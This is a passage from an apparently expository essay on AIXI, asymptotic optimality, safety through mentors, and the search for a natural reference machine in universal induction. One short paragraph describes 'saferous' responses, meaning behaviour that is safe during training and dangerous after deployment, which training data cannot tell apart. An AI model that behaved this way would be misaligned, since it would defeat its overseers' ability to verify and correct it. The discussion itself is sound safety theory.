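These machines can be dismissed as contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines "should be considered unnatural", although they have no general account of what makes a machine natural. It is hard to imagine anyone choosing a programming language in which an agent loses all future reward if it ever guesses anything but 2.

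But AIXI has a related problem on every reference machine. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would come to perform optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports. Whatever positive weights the agent starts with, at some point it decides that its present strategy is good enough and that further experiments aren't worthwhile. If the environment then changes in a way that only an experiment would reveal, the agent doesn't detect the change. For every version of AIXI, there is a computable environment in which, from some round on, its value is exactly 1/2 below the best possible.

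Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with an ordinary prior. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward, and spreads the other half over all possible starting rounds, with less on later ones. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying the risky action in the first round and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

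Now suppose the agent tries the risky action in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay has risen to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455,

where 0.45 is the value of losing one round and then playing safe. The safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent never experiments again. If the risky action starts paying in round 200, it will earn half of what it could have earned for the rest of time. Different priors would make it stop at different points, but no prior would make it optimal in every computable environment.

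### Exploration as a remedy

If the trouble is that AIXI explores too little, we can add exploration. The usual standard for such agents is *asymptotic optimality*, which compares the agent's value at each round with the best value still available from that point. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero, which allows experiments that lose reward as long as they take up a shrinking fraction of its time. Neither definition includes a prior or a reference machine.

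Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon (how far it looks ahead) does not grow too fast. It behaves like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring. It then explores for the length of its horizon, choosing the actions from which it expects to learn most. The threshold falls over time, but the total amount to learn is finite, so these exploration periods become rarer.

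*Thompson sampling* explores by chance. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior from the coin example, it draws the threat about 999 times out of 1,000 and guesses 2. Otherwise it draws an environment without the threat, and if the best policy there is to guess 1, it soon finds out that nothing terrible happens. A smaller ε makes the wait for such a draw longer, but not endless. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers possible.

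In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the theorem they relied on covers only deterministic agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores at random and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, as long as its horizon is bounded.

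These guarantees don't keep an agent out of traps. An agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal, because nothing better is available from there. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that every agent with such a guarantee has this problem. Suppose an agent has tried some sequence of actions n times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give full reward forever after one more try. The agent never becomes optimal in that environment, so an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying every sequence.

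If an asymptotically optimal agent can repeatedly reach a situation where it could destroy itself, it eventually will, unless it loses the ability to do so. For an advanced agent, that loss would be a serious handicap. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly full reward forever. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the result with a childhood memory: one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and by never testing it he gave up asymptotic optimality. Given the theorem, they find it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

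We could avoid traps by narrowing the class of environments. Leike's thesis shows that if agents can always recover from mistakes, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, an asymptotically optimal agent also loses close to zero reward per round on average in the long run, compared with following the best policy from the start. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) studies an agent that explores differently, by acting on favourable assumptions about its environment, and obtains its guarantee for any finite or compact class. Both results require someone to decide which environments to leave out.

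Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a reference machine, but it also can't replace Υ as a measure. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal even for the class of all deterministic computable environments. Every chess program therefore fails to meet the standard, and so do people and crows if a computer could in principle simulate them. Since they all fail, the standard can't rank any of the agents that Legg and Hutter wanted to compare.

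### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends the guarantees for agents that explore to AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future reward for each possible action without modelling the environment. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a small constant rate. Kim and Lee prove that its gap eventually stays below any chosen margin, provided that its set of hypotheses includes the true odds of its own future rewards. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.95, the theorem requires at most one random action in 2,000. The same method repairs an earlier proof for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour, provided that Self-AIXI also acts at random occasionally.

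Kim and Lee also prove that an agent with this property comes close to the best possible value in every mixture of the environments in the class. After a long enough history, its expected future reward is therefore nearly optimal on every reference machine. This does not make Υ independent of the machine, because Υ counts reward from the first round, when AIQI may still be far from optimal. An agent that never stops taking random actions will also eventually fall into any trap that stays within reach.

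Other agents make the problem harder, since they also learn and change their behaviour. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a hypothesis set broad enough to include other agents of the same kind. They prove that the players' strategies in an unknown game become nearly the best replies to one another, but the proof requires the players to use Thompson sampling, because agents that simply maximise expected reward may not explore enough. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that also treat themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. This optimality is again relative, and a dogmatic agent that obeys its policy also achieves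 it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) turns the fear that paralyses the dogmatic AIXI into a safety feature. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new, so it avoids novelty. One or more trusted mentors, human or artificial, explore on its behalf. They take over whenever the agent's expectations fall too low, and also at random times. The chance that a random takeover begins in a given round falls from 1 in 10 at round 1,000 to 1 in 100 at round 1,000,000.

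Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor in almost all rounds. They bound the sum, over all rounds, of the agent's squared shortfall in value relative to the best mentor. Unlike any known result for AIXI, this bound depends only mildly on the reference machine, because it depends on the true environment's weight only through the logarithm. Making that environment's program c bits longer adds an amount proportional to c to the bound, whereas it could change Υ by a factor of up to 2^c. On any machine, the bound divided by the number of rounds approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

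The constants are large, though. With a single mentor, L = 10 and a true environment of 100 bits, the bound gives no guarantee for roughly the first 60 trillion rounds, and adding 300 bits to the environment makes that period 64 times longer. The guarantee is also relative to the agent's mentors. Someone has to choose them, and if the mentors never discover a better strategy, the agent may not either.

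## The search for a natural reference machine

A rule that excludes the machines Leike and Hutter call unnatural needs a definition of "natural". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter's list of unsolved questions in the field, ranks this question as the most important and probably the hardest. It suggests starting modestly, by listing properties that a good reference machine should have and showing that at least one machine has them all. The invariance theorems let predictors do without an answer, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that no such theorem can exist for AIXI. For ranking agents, the number of machines with all the properties also matters, since two such machines may still rank agents differently.

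### The smallest machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the size of the machine's rule table, measured by its number of states and symbols. A small table has little room for a built-in chess program. If one universal machine were smaller than all the others, it would be an obvious choice for the reference machine.

A universal machine can have fewer states if it has more symbols, and vice versa. Mathematicians have built universal machines with 15 states and 2 symbols, 4 states and 6 symbols, and 2 states and 18 symbols. The first has the fewest symbols, the third has the fewest states, and the second has the smallest table, with 24 entries against 30 and 36, so which machine is smallest depends on what is counted. A machine with 2 states and 3 symbols is also universal if someone first fills its infinite tape with a suitable pattern, but whether it counts depends on whether such a tape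 can be called empty.

Even if we agreed on how to measure a machine's size, several machines could tie for smallest. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the smallest machine's table gives another machine of the same size, but the new machine assigns 10111 the complexity that the old one assigned 01000. A small table doesn't guarantee short programs either. The invariance theorem doesn't hold for a universal machine that reads its program as a long row of ones, and no limit on the number of states and symbols would rule out wasteful codes of that kind.

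We could instead measure a machine's simplicity by the length of the program that describes it in some minimal language. But that language is also a universal machine, and every universal machine is simplest by its own measure. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* defines the *emulation complexity* of a machine as the number of bits another machine has to read before it permanently behaves like the first. Any machine needs zero bits to behave like itself and at least one to behave like a different machine. So if we measure simplicity in a language with chess built in, that language is the simplest one.

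### Choosing a code instead of a machine

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* treats the choice of a reference machine as the choice of a code for describing Turing machines, and argues that a code is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. A universal machine reads a description of some Turing machine and then does what that machine would do. Program lengths depend only on which output the universal machine gives for each input, so two universal machines that accept the same descriptions assign the same complexity to every string, however many states or symbols they have.

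This does remove some irrelevant detail, and a natural-looking code is easy to sketch. We can list all Turing machines by the size of their tables, order those of equal size alphabetically, and refer to each machine by its number in the list. But when we write that number in bits, there are several ways to mark where it ends. The code that Bédard uses takes 61 bits for a number with 30 binary digits. Another code takes 41 bits, because it uses Bédard's method only for the number of digits and then gives the digits themselves.

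For a number with a single digit, the first code takes 3 bits and the second takes 4, so the first slightly favours machines at the very start of the list. The second strongly favours those further down. If an environment's shortest program refers to the machine with the 30-digit number, the environment's weight differs by a factor of about a million between the two codes. Neither code is contrived, and a programmer might choose either without much thought. According to the treatise itself, the argument "by no means solves the problem".

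### Short compilers in both directions

Perhaps natural machines should be able to run each other's programs with little extra code. Müller describes a machine that would fail this test. Let *s* be the result of a million coin tosses, and take some ordinary universal machine. The ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for *s*, so if we feed it random bits, the chance that it prints *s* is around 2^−1,000,000. Define a bad machine that prints *s* if its program is a single 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. The bad machine is universal, but random bits make it print *s* at least half the time.

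The bad machine needs only one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs. The reverse takes about a million bits, because we have to supply the ordinary machine with the whole of *s*. A rule that allows compilers of up to 1,000 bits in each direction would exclude the bad machine.

Such a rule leaves a finite number of machines. A compiler is a string of bits, and each string makes the ordinary machine behave like at most one other machine. There are 2^(L+1) − 1 strings of up to L bits, so at most that many machines can meet a limit of L. The maximum is about 2.5 × 10^30 machines for a limit of 100 bits and 2,047 for a limit of 10 bits. Even the 10-bit limit may leave disagreement about rankings, since a change of two bits in each direction reversed the order of two agents in the example with three environments. A dogmatic prior that enforces a very simple policy also needs only fairly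 short compilers.

The rule also requires a machine to measure from, and Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the choice to that machine. If we measure from the bad machine, the ordinary one counts as far away, because one of the two compilers between them is still a million bits long.

If we do without a centre and require only that natural machines be close to one another, small distances can add up to a large one. Müller proves that if one machine can emulate a second with 100 bits, and the second a third with 100 bits, the first can emulate the third with at most 200. Starting from the ordinary machine, we could build in the first 100 bits of *s*, then another 100, and so on. After 10,000 steps we would have a machine very like the bad one, although each machine on the way is close to its neighbours. Any border between natural and unnatural machines would therefore have to run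 between two that are almost the same.

### Machines that emulate one another at random

Getting from the bad machine to the ordinary one takes one bit, while getting back takes a million, and this difference doesn't seem to depend on which machine we measure from. Müller, a mathematician then at the Technical University of Berlin, tried to turn it into an objective weighting of machines. If machines kept turning into one another at random, a contrived machine should come up rarely, because the exact bits that lead to it are unlikely to occur by chance. The long-run frequencies could then serve as weights for averaging over machines.

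The process works one bit at a time. If we give a universal machine a 0 as its first bit, its response to all further input defines a new machine. Giving it a 1 instead defines another. At least one of these two machines is universal. If only one is, the process moves to that one, and if both are, it moves to either with equal probability. Since each move depends only on the current machine, the process is a *Markov chain*.

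Suppose for a moment that there were only two machines. At each step, the ordinary one turns into the bad one with a probability of 1/1,000, and the bad one turns into the ordinary one with a probability of 1/2. In the long run, moves in the two directions have to balance, so the process spends 500 times as long at the ordinary machine, or about 99.8 per cent of the time. It doesn't matter where it starts. Frequencies that a further step leaves unchanged are a *stationary distribution*. For all universal machines together, they would have to satisfy

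μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(V → U),

where μ(U) is the frequency of machine U, P(V → U) is the probability that V turns into U in one step, and the sum includes every universal machine V. The probability of a string would then be its average probability over all machines, weighted by μ, and nobody would have to choose a reference machine.

Müller proves that no such frequencies exist. The proof constructs a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block contains only zeros, M₁ passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it goes on to the next block. After the one-bit block, M₁ has become a machine M₂ that starts with a two-bit block, after the next it has become M₃, and so on. These machines are all different, and each Mₙ is universal because starting its input with n zeros makes it run the ordinary machine on the rest.

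But the way back gets harder to find. The chance of it is 1/2 in the first block, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The probability that the process never finds it is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.289.

Any universal machine can turn into M₁ with some finite string of bits. Wherever the process starts, it therefore eventually gets stuck in the series that begins with M₁, and the long-run frequency of every machine is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, since each machine in the series mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself. The original idea was based on how hard a machine is to reach, but a machine can also be common because it is hard to leave.

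Müller's second proof suggests that even a cleverer process could not avoid this problem. Imagine a relabelling that exchanges *s* with a string of a million zeros and leaves every other string alone. Applying it to the outputs of the ordinary machine gives a machine with a short program for *s* and no short program for the zeros. This relabelled machine looks just as contrived as the bad one. However, any bits that turn one machine into another also turn the relabelled version of the first into the relabelled version of the second. Relabelling twice restores the original, so it takes exactly as many bits to get from the ordinary machine to the relabelled one as to get back. Without the difference that exposed the bad machine, we can't tell from the pattern of emulation which of the two machines is the natural one.

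A stationary distribution on all universal machines would therefore have to give *s* and the string of zeros the same probability. Since other relabellings exchange *s* with any other string, infinitely many strings would need the same probability, which could only be zero.

Müller illustrates the relabelling with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of one arrangement of the particles, a physicist first has to write it down as a string. The physicist can list the positions before or after the velocities, and can choose from many number formats. If no information is lost, a computable relabelling can convert any of these formats into any other, and nothing about the gas makes one format more natural than another. Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the machine must fail because of this ambiguity.

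He argues for this general conclusion but does not prove it for every conceivable method. His argument is convincing for any method based only on how machines emulate one another. We could still prefer the ordinary machine because long runs of zeros occur in the world more often than *s* does, but then we are using our knowledge of the world to choose the machine. The crow's interface has the same problem, since each way of matching symbols to sights and pecks relabels the environments. Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

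Part of the idea still works if we restrict the set of machines. We can choose a reset word, such as 11, and a home machine, and admit only machines that switch to the home machine whenever the reset word appears in their input. From any machine, the process then has at least a one-in-four chance of being at the home machine two steps later, so it keeps returning there. The set is infinite, and the process on it has a stationary distribution in which the home machine has a probability of at least one quarter.

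In any set of machines with a stationary distribution, the emulation complexities limit how much the machines' frequencies can differ. If two machines can emulate each other with 10 bits, neither is more than 1,024 times as common as the other. For a pair like the ordinary and the bad machine, the limit only ensures that the bad one is at most twice as common, so it does not prove that contrived machines are rare. Some peculiarities of single machines do cancel out. For example, if every machine in the set has a counterpart that produces the same output with all the bits flipped, then 10111 and 01000 are equally probable.

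But a different reset word or home machine gives a different set with different frequencies. Müller also proves that relabelling all the outputs in a working set gives another working set, in which each relabelled machine keeps its original frequency, so no single set can be the natural one. His approach replaces the choice of one machine with the choice of a set of machines, and in his example that choice includes a home machine, which is effectively a reference machine.

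### Averaging over all machines

If no objective weights for machines exist, we can still choose some weights and average over the machines anyway. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, which appeared in August 2026, works this out for prediction. It gives every universal machine U a weight H(U), the *hyperprior*, and defines the probability of a string x as

P(x) = Σ H(U) · P_U(x),

where P_U(x) is the probability of x on machine U. No program can pick out exactly the universal machines from a list of all machines, because universality is undecidable. The paper proves that this does no harm. As long as the list contains all the universal machines, including others doesn't change the class of priors that one can obtain.

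That class is the same one we get by choosing a single machine. An average over machines is itself a weighted average of environments, and each such average is the prior of some universal machine. Conversely, we can write the prior of any single machine, however contrived, as an average over all machines. We give nearly all the weight to a slightly altered version of that machine and spread the tiny remainder over the rest, choosing the alteration so that it exactly offsets what the remainder contributes. Even a dogmatic prior is therefore an average over all universal machines.

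In the example with three environments, averaging over U and V leaves the ranking of the agents dependent on the weights. Agent 1 was ahead on U and agent 2 on V. With equal weights, both agents average exactly 0.40625. If either machine has 51 per cent of the weight, the agent that was ahead on that machine has the higher average.

The hyperprior lets the predictor learn from many separate sequences. After each sequence, the predictor multiplies every machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave to that sequence, so machines that predict the data better gain weight relative to the others. Suppose the sequences come from a source whose weight in the hyperprior is 2^−100. The predictor's total log loss then exceeds the source's by less than 100 bits, which averages less than 0.01 bits per sequence over 10,000 sequences. This doesn't help with Υ, because its weights stay fixed.

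The paper grants that its predictor depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. For Hutter's open problem, it concludes that a class of machines can have desirable properties that the others lack only if we restrict the weights we put on universal machines, because arbitrary weights bring back every prior that the class was supposed to exclude.

### Treating reward and punishment alike

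Leike and Hutter asked what other properties would be desirable in a reference machine, and *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* proposes one. Alexander and Hutter let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that environments can also punish. Every environment then has a mirror image, in which each reward r becomes −r. Every agent also has a mirror image, which responds to punishments as the original responds to rewards. They require an environment and its mirror image to have the same complexity, because they regard positive rewards and negative punishments as a mere convention and think a reference machine shouldn't favour it over the opposite one.

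Given a suitable way of writing histories as strings, we can adapt any universal machine to meet this condition. Every program for the new machine starts with an extra bit that specifies whether to reverse the signs of the rewards. Flipping this bit turns any program that describes an environment into one of the same length that describes the environment's mirror image.

On a symmetric machine, an agent and its mirror image have opposite scores, such as 0.2 and −0.2. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score must be zero. For example, an agent that always takes the same action may be lucky in one environment, but it loses just as much in the mirror-image environment, which has the same weight. A chess program like Deep Blue, which plays to win even if winning brings punishment, also scores zero, as does an agent that acts at random. Symmetry therefore guarantees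 that these agents tie, whichever symmetric machine is used.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two versions of the condition. A measure is *weakly* symmetric if every agent that is its own mirror image scores zero, and *strongly* symmetric if every agent has the opposite score to its mirror image. They prove that the two are equivalent, although the second looks more demanding. Any agent can be mixed with its mirror image by a coin toss at the start. The mixture is its own mirror image, so it scores zero under weak symmetry. Its score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so those must be opposite. They think this equivalence gives some support to the idea that symmetry is desirable in itself, though they add that such properties have proved elusive.

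The meaning of a negative score is less clear. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure. The absolute value measures how well an agent can push its total reward to either extreme, while the ordinary score measures performance.

Infinitely many machines are symmetric, and they can give different intelligence scores to any agent that responds to rewards. Hibbard's construction gives a weight of one half to an environment of our choice. If we add a bit for the sign of the rewards, that environment and its mirror image each get a weight of one quarter, and all other environments get as little weight as we like.

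Suppose the chosen environment gives a reward of 0.1 after the agent's first action, whatever it is. It then gives another 0.5 if the agent switches to a different action, and nothing after that. The table shows the total rewards of three agents.

| Agent | Environment | Mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the same action | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Repeats an action after a reward, switches after a punishment | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
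| Switches after a reward, repeats an action after a punishment | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

With a quarter of the weight on each environment, the agent that learns in the usual way scores about −0.125, below the agent that never learns, while the agent that does the opposite of what its rewards suggest scores about 0.125. The machine that produces this ranking treats rewards and punishments exactly alike. Alexander and Hutter describe another symmetric machine, on which no program can determine in general whether an agent's score is positive or negative, because the sign may depend on whether some other program ever halts.

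We can add more symmetries in the same way. Alexander and Hutter leave it as an exercise to show that any machine can be adapted to treat all relabellings of the actions alike. Four actions have 24 relabellings, so a five-bit keyword can name any of them. An agent's score then stays the same when we relabel its actions, and a similar keyword does the same for observations. This removes part of the convention about the interface, since it no longer matters which symbol stands for which of the crow's pecks.

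Symmetry can't remove every arbitrary label from a reference machine. Since infinitely many environments can't share the same positive weight, a machine can treat only finitely many versions of any environment alike. Even a finite number can be too many. The machine behind the indifference prior treats two levers alike even if their labels change from round to round, and all agents tie on it, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. But with too little symmetry, a machine can favour almost any agent that learns. Someone has to decide which relabellings make no difference, and for a crow or a person that depends on what the labels stand for.

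## The reference machine as prior knowledge

Someone who has to decide which labels matter may as well use what they know about the world. Ray Solomonoff took this view in later papers, treating the reference machine as the store of a reasoner's prior knowledge. Two people who know different things may then reasonably use different machines. This fits what Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view" of induction. Probability theory provides rules for revising beliefs when evidence comes in, but not for choosing which beliefs to start with, and no starting point suits every possible world.

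### Knowledge inside the machine and knowledge from experience

Suppose a sequence repeats one image forever, and the shortest program for the image has a million bits. On an ordinary machine, the error bound allows about a million errors. If the machine already contains the image, the program only needs an instruction to repeat it, and the bound falls to a few errors. After seeing the image once, a predictor on the ordinary machine does about as well. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, its future errors depend on how complex the rest of the sequence is, given the part already seen.

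The treatise therefore offers two ways of supplying background knowledge. One is to give the knowledge to every program as an extra input that doesn't count toward the program's length, which shortens the programs for related environments. The other is to put the knowledge at the start of the sequence, as if the predictor had observed it. The treatise recommends the extra input for a partial theory and the longer sequence for earlier observations, and considers the two nearly equivalent in theory.

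Ebtekar and colleagues show that building background knowledge into the reference machine can have a different effect from letting the predictor observe it. Suppose the background knowledge is a long row of zeros. If the predictor has observed the zeros, the probability it gives to a 1 as the next bit approaches zero as the row gets longer. If the row is only an extra input, that probability stays above some fixed positive number, however long the row is, because the predictor is starting a new sequence on which the rule "always 1" has not yet made any errors. So building facts into the machine doesn't commit the predictor to expecting more of the same, as observing them would.

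### Green, grue and the choice of basic words

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why some such knowledge has to come first. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two incompatible forecasts about emeralds people dig up after that date.

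Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words are basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would need the date to define "green". They would define it as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

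In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) links this puzzle to the choice of universal machine and gives a version in bits. Suppose a sequence has so far consisted of a thousand 1s. On an ordinary machine, the program for endless 1s is shorter than the program for a thousand 1s followed by zeros, which has to specify the number 1,000. A second machine works like the first but flips every output bit after the thousandth. Each program for endless 1s on the first machine produces a thousand 1s followed by zeros on the second, and vice versa. Predictors based on the two machines therefore make opposite forecasts for the next bit with equal confidence.

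The puzzle also arises for Ebtekar and colleagues' learner, who has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The obvious rule is that every number gives itself. The remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits all three observations, but it gives 9 for 0. A statistician might defend the obvious rule by saying that it belongs to a small family, the 361 formulas of the form ax + b, and that a small family is less likely to fit by accident. But the rival formula also belongs to a family of 361, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This second family looks tailored to the data only to someone who already prefers the first.

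They also apply the puzzle to AI safety. Call a response "saferous" if it is safe during training and dangerous after deployment. Training a system on safe responses is then also training it on saferous ones, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity adds anything to Solomonoff's theory, because choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights of a mixture. The usual construction feeds a universal machine the results of fair coin tosses, which makes short programs more likely. Sterkenburg points out that many other random sources yield the same set of predictors, if one considers all suitable universal machines in each case. A program's probability therefore need not be determined by its length. With a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, for example, a program of ten heads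 is about 58 times as likely as one of ten tails, although both have ten bits.

The same difficulty affects the advice to treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time, so the advice rules out no computable method until someone specifies a machine. Sterkenburg thinks arguments for a particular machine look "suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about what kind of data to expect.

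One of Sterkenburg's examples is a finding by Chris Mingard and colleagues that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a common file-compression method can describe briefly. They see a similarity to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but thinks it is more useful to study this particular bias, and the data it suits, than to treat it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

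This criticism barely weakens the subjective view, whose supporters don't claim that the machine is neutral. Someone who expects emeralds to stay green can use a machine on which "green" has a short program. The criticism is more serious for Υ, because Legg and Hutter give Occam's razor as the reason for their weights. If simplicity only restates what the person choosing the machine already expected, the razor can't justify those expectations to anyone else.

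### A public machine with a private oracle

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language and propose to favour what is *accessible* from a given state of knowledge. One way to describe *Hamlet* is to write out the whole play. A compressed file is shorter, but the reader needs software to open it. A download command is shorter still, but requires an internet connection. For someone who has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

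They formalise this by giving the reference machine two inputs. One is the program, whose length counts as before, and the other is an *oracle*, a store of background knowledge that the program can consult. They want the machine itself to be a *Schelling point*, a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to make it too. Each person's oracle holds whatever is particular to them, including interpreters for their preferred programming languages. In one illustration, the machine is the command line of a computer, and the oracle is a snapshot of its disks and the World Wide Web.

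They prove that the log loss of Solomonoff's predictor with such an oracle exceeds any rival's on the same data by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the oracle lacks. They measure that information by how much more probable the data become when the rival's program is added to the oracle. If the data become eight times as probable, the program contains three bits of information about them, and the rival's log loss can be lower by at most about three bits. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information from the oracle and random bits. A rival can therefore predict much better only if its program already contained information about the data.

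A finite oracle adds nothing mathematically because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, one can hard-code it into another universal machine that gives the same results with an empty oracle. But keeping the oracle separate makes people state what they are assuming. Suppose the shortest program for chess against a fixed opponent has 1,000 bits on the public machine. If the oracle contains the rules and the opponent, a 20-bit pointer might be enough, and the weight of chess would increase by a factor of 2^980. A machine with chess built in could raise Deep Blue's score just as much, but readers would have to study the machine to find out why, whereas a tester using an oracle would have to report that it contained chess.

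Someone still has to choose the public machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest one that is accessible from physics and keeps the constants in their proofs small. If common knowledge includes several machines, interpreters for all of them can go at the start of the oracle, so that a program needs only a short pointer to the one it uses. With three machines, the pointers could be 0, 10 and 11, which makes one pointer a bit shorter than the other two. That difference would hardly affect a predictor. But in the earlier example with three environments, the two agents tied exactly when both machines had equal weight, and any extra weight on one machine decided which agent ranked higher.

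A tester can't avoid favouring some environments by putting everything into the oracle. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, which in Jorge Luis Borges's story holds every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text, unless the library gave some books a special place. An oracle is useful only because it leaves things out or makes some easier to find than others. To rank a person, a crow and a chess program, someone must also decide whose knowledge goes into the oracle. The contents of a public library would shorten the programs for environments that people have written about, but crows know other environments better.

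The guarantee covers log loss but does not extend to Υ. Log loss lets a predictor hedge by giving each outcome some probability. If the predictor must instead name the next bit, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time, while "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Such a sequence is uncomputable and, as Ebtekar and colleagues say, hardly natural. But agents have to commit to actions, and even a small constant can be too large for them, because ten extra bits are enough to make AIXI follow almost any policy.

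### Keeping only what every machine agrees on

Müller had tried to find objective weights for universal machines and proved that his method could not supply them. *Law without law* instead allows all the machines and accepts fewer predictions. It proposes a physical theory in which algorithmic probability gives the chances of what an observer sees next, based only on the observer's present state. Anyone may calculate with any universal machine, but only conclusions that are the same for every machine count as the theory's predictions.

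Müller compares this to the change from Newton's mechanics, which predicts definite outcomes, to quantum theory, which gives only probabilities. Müller's own theory gives a set of probability distributions and no way to choose among them. A user must pick one machine and keep it, because otherwise they could switch machines after every bit and get any forecast they liked.

McQueen and Müller (2026) restate the rule in *Realism about the external world*, a written debate in which McQueen criticises the theory and Müller defends it. They explain that the rule still allows many claims because universal priors are unusually close to one another. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is almost fair, yet it is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to produce a thousand heads in a row, and the ratio grows with the number of tosses. By contrast, if two universal priors differ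 by a factor of at most 1,024, that limit holds for strings of any length. The claims the rule allows are therefore mainly about long strings. McQueen and Müller compare the rule to physics calculations that are valid only when some quantity is small. Physicists know how to use the results, although nobody has defined exactly what "small" means.

One surviving claim is that regularities persist. On every machine, if a program can check whether a pattern has held so far, and the pattern can always continue, then after enough confirmations it will very probably hold next time too. The number of confirmations needed depends on the machine.

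Before the switch date, the rule doesn't determine whether to expect green or grue. Müller proves that the set of all these priors stays the same under any computable relabelling that preserves the length of strings and the order in which they grow. Flipping every bit after the thousandth is such a relabelling, so if every machine predicted another 1 after a thousand 1s, every machine would also have to predict a 0, which is impossible. Müller replies that the theorem about regularities concerns only the long run, and that the simpler regularity should establish itself sooner. But on the machine that flips the later bits, the regularity with the switch is simpler.

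Applied to Υ, the rule removes every statement that one particular agent is more intelligent than another, because for every such ranking there is a reference machine that reverses it. The statements that remain would not help anyone compare a crow with a chess program. It is still true that agents with the same value in every computable environment tie, that a coin-toss mixture of two agents never ranks above or below both, and that the AIXI defined for each machine ranks highest under that machine.

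Some long-run claims about rankings hold on every reference machine, as some do for predictions, but they concern series of agents. Suppose one agent never pulls a lever, while each agent in a series waits longer than the last, pulls it once and never touches it again. One environment gives its entire reward of 1 at the first pull, however late, so every agent in the series gains the same amount there. By pulling, an agent can lose only the reward that other environments would still have given. Because no environment gives more than 1 in total, that remainder shrinks towards zero as the wait gets longer. On every machine, therefore, an agent that waits long enough ranks above the one that never pulls.

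This claim has the same form as the one about regularities, and the same weakness. Whether a wait of a million rounds is enough depends on the machine, and for any given wait, some machine gives the top rank to the agent that never pulls. A particular crow's score contains no quantity that a tester could increase until the machines agreed.

### A prior for a believer and a yardstick for a judge

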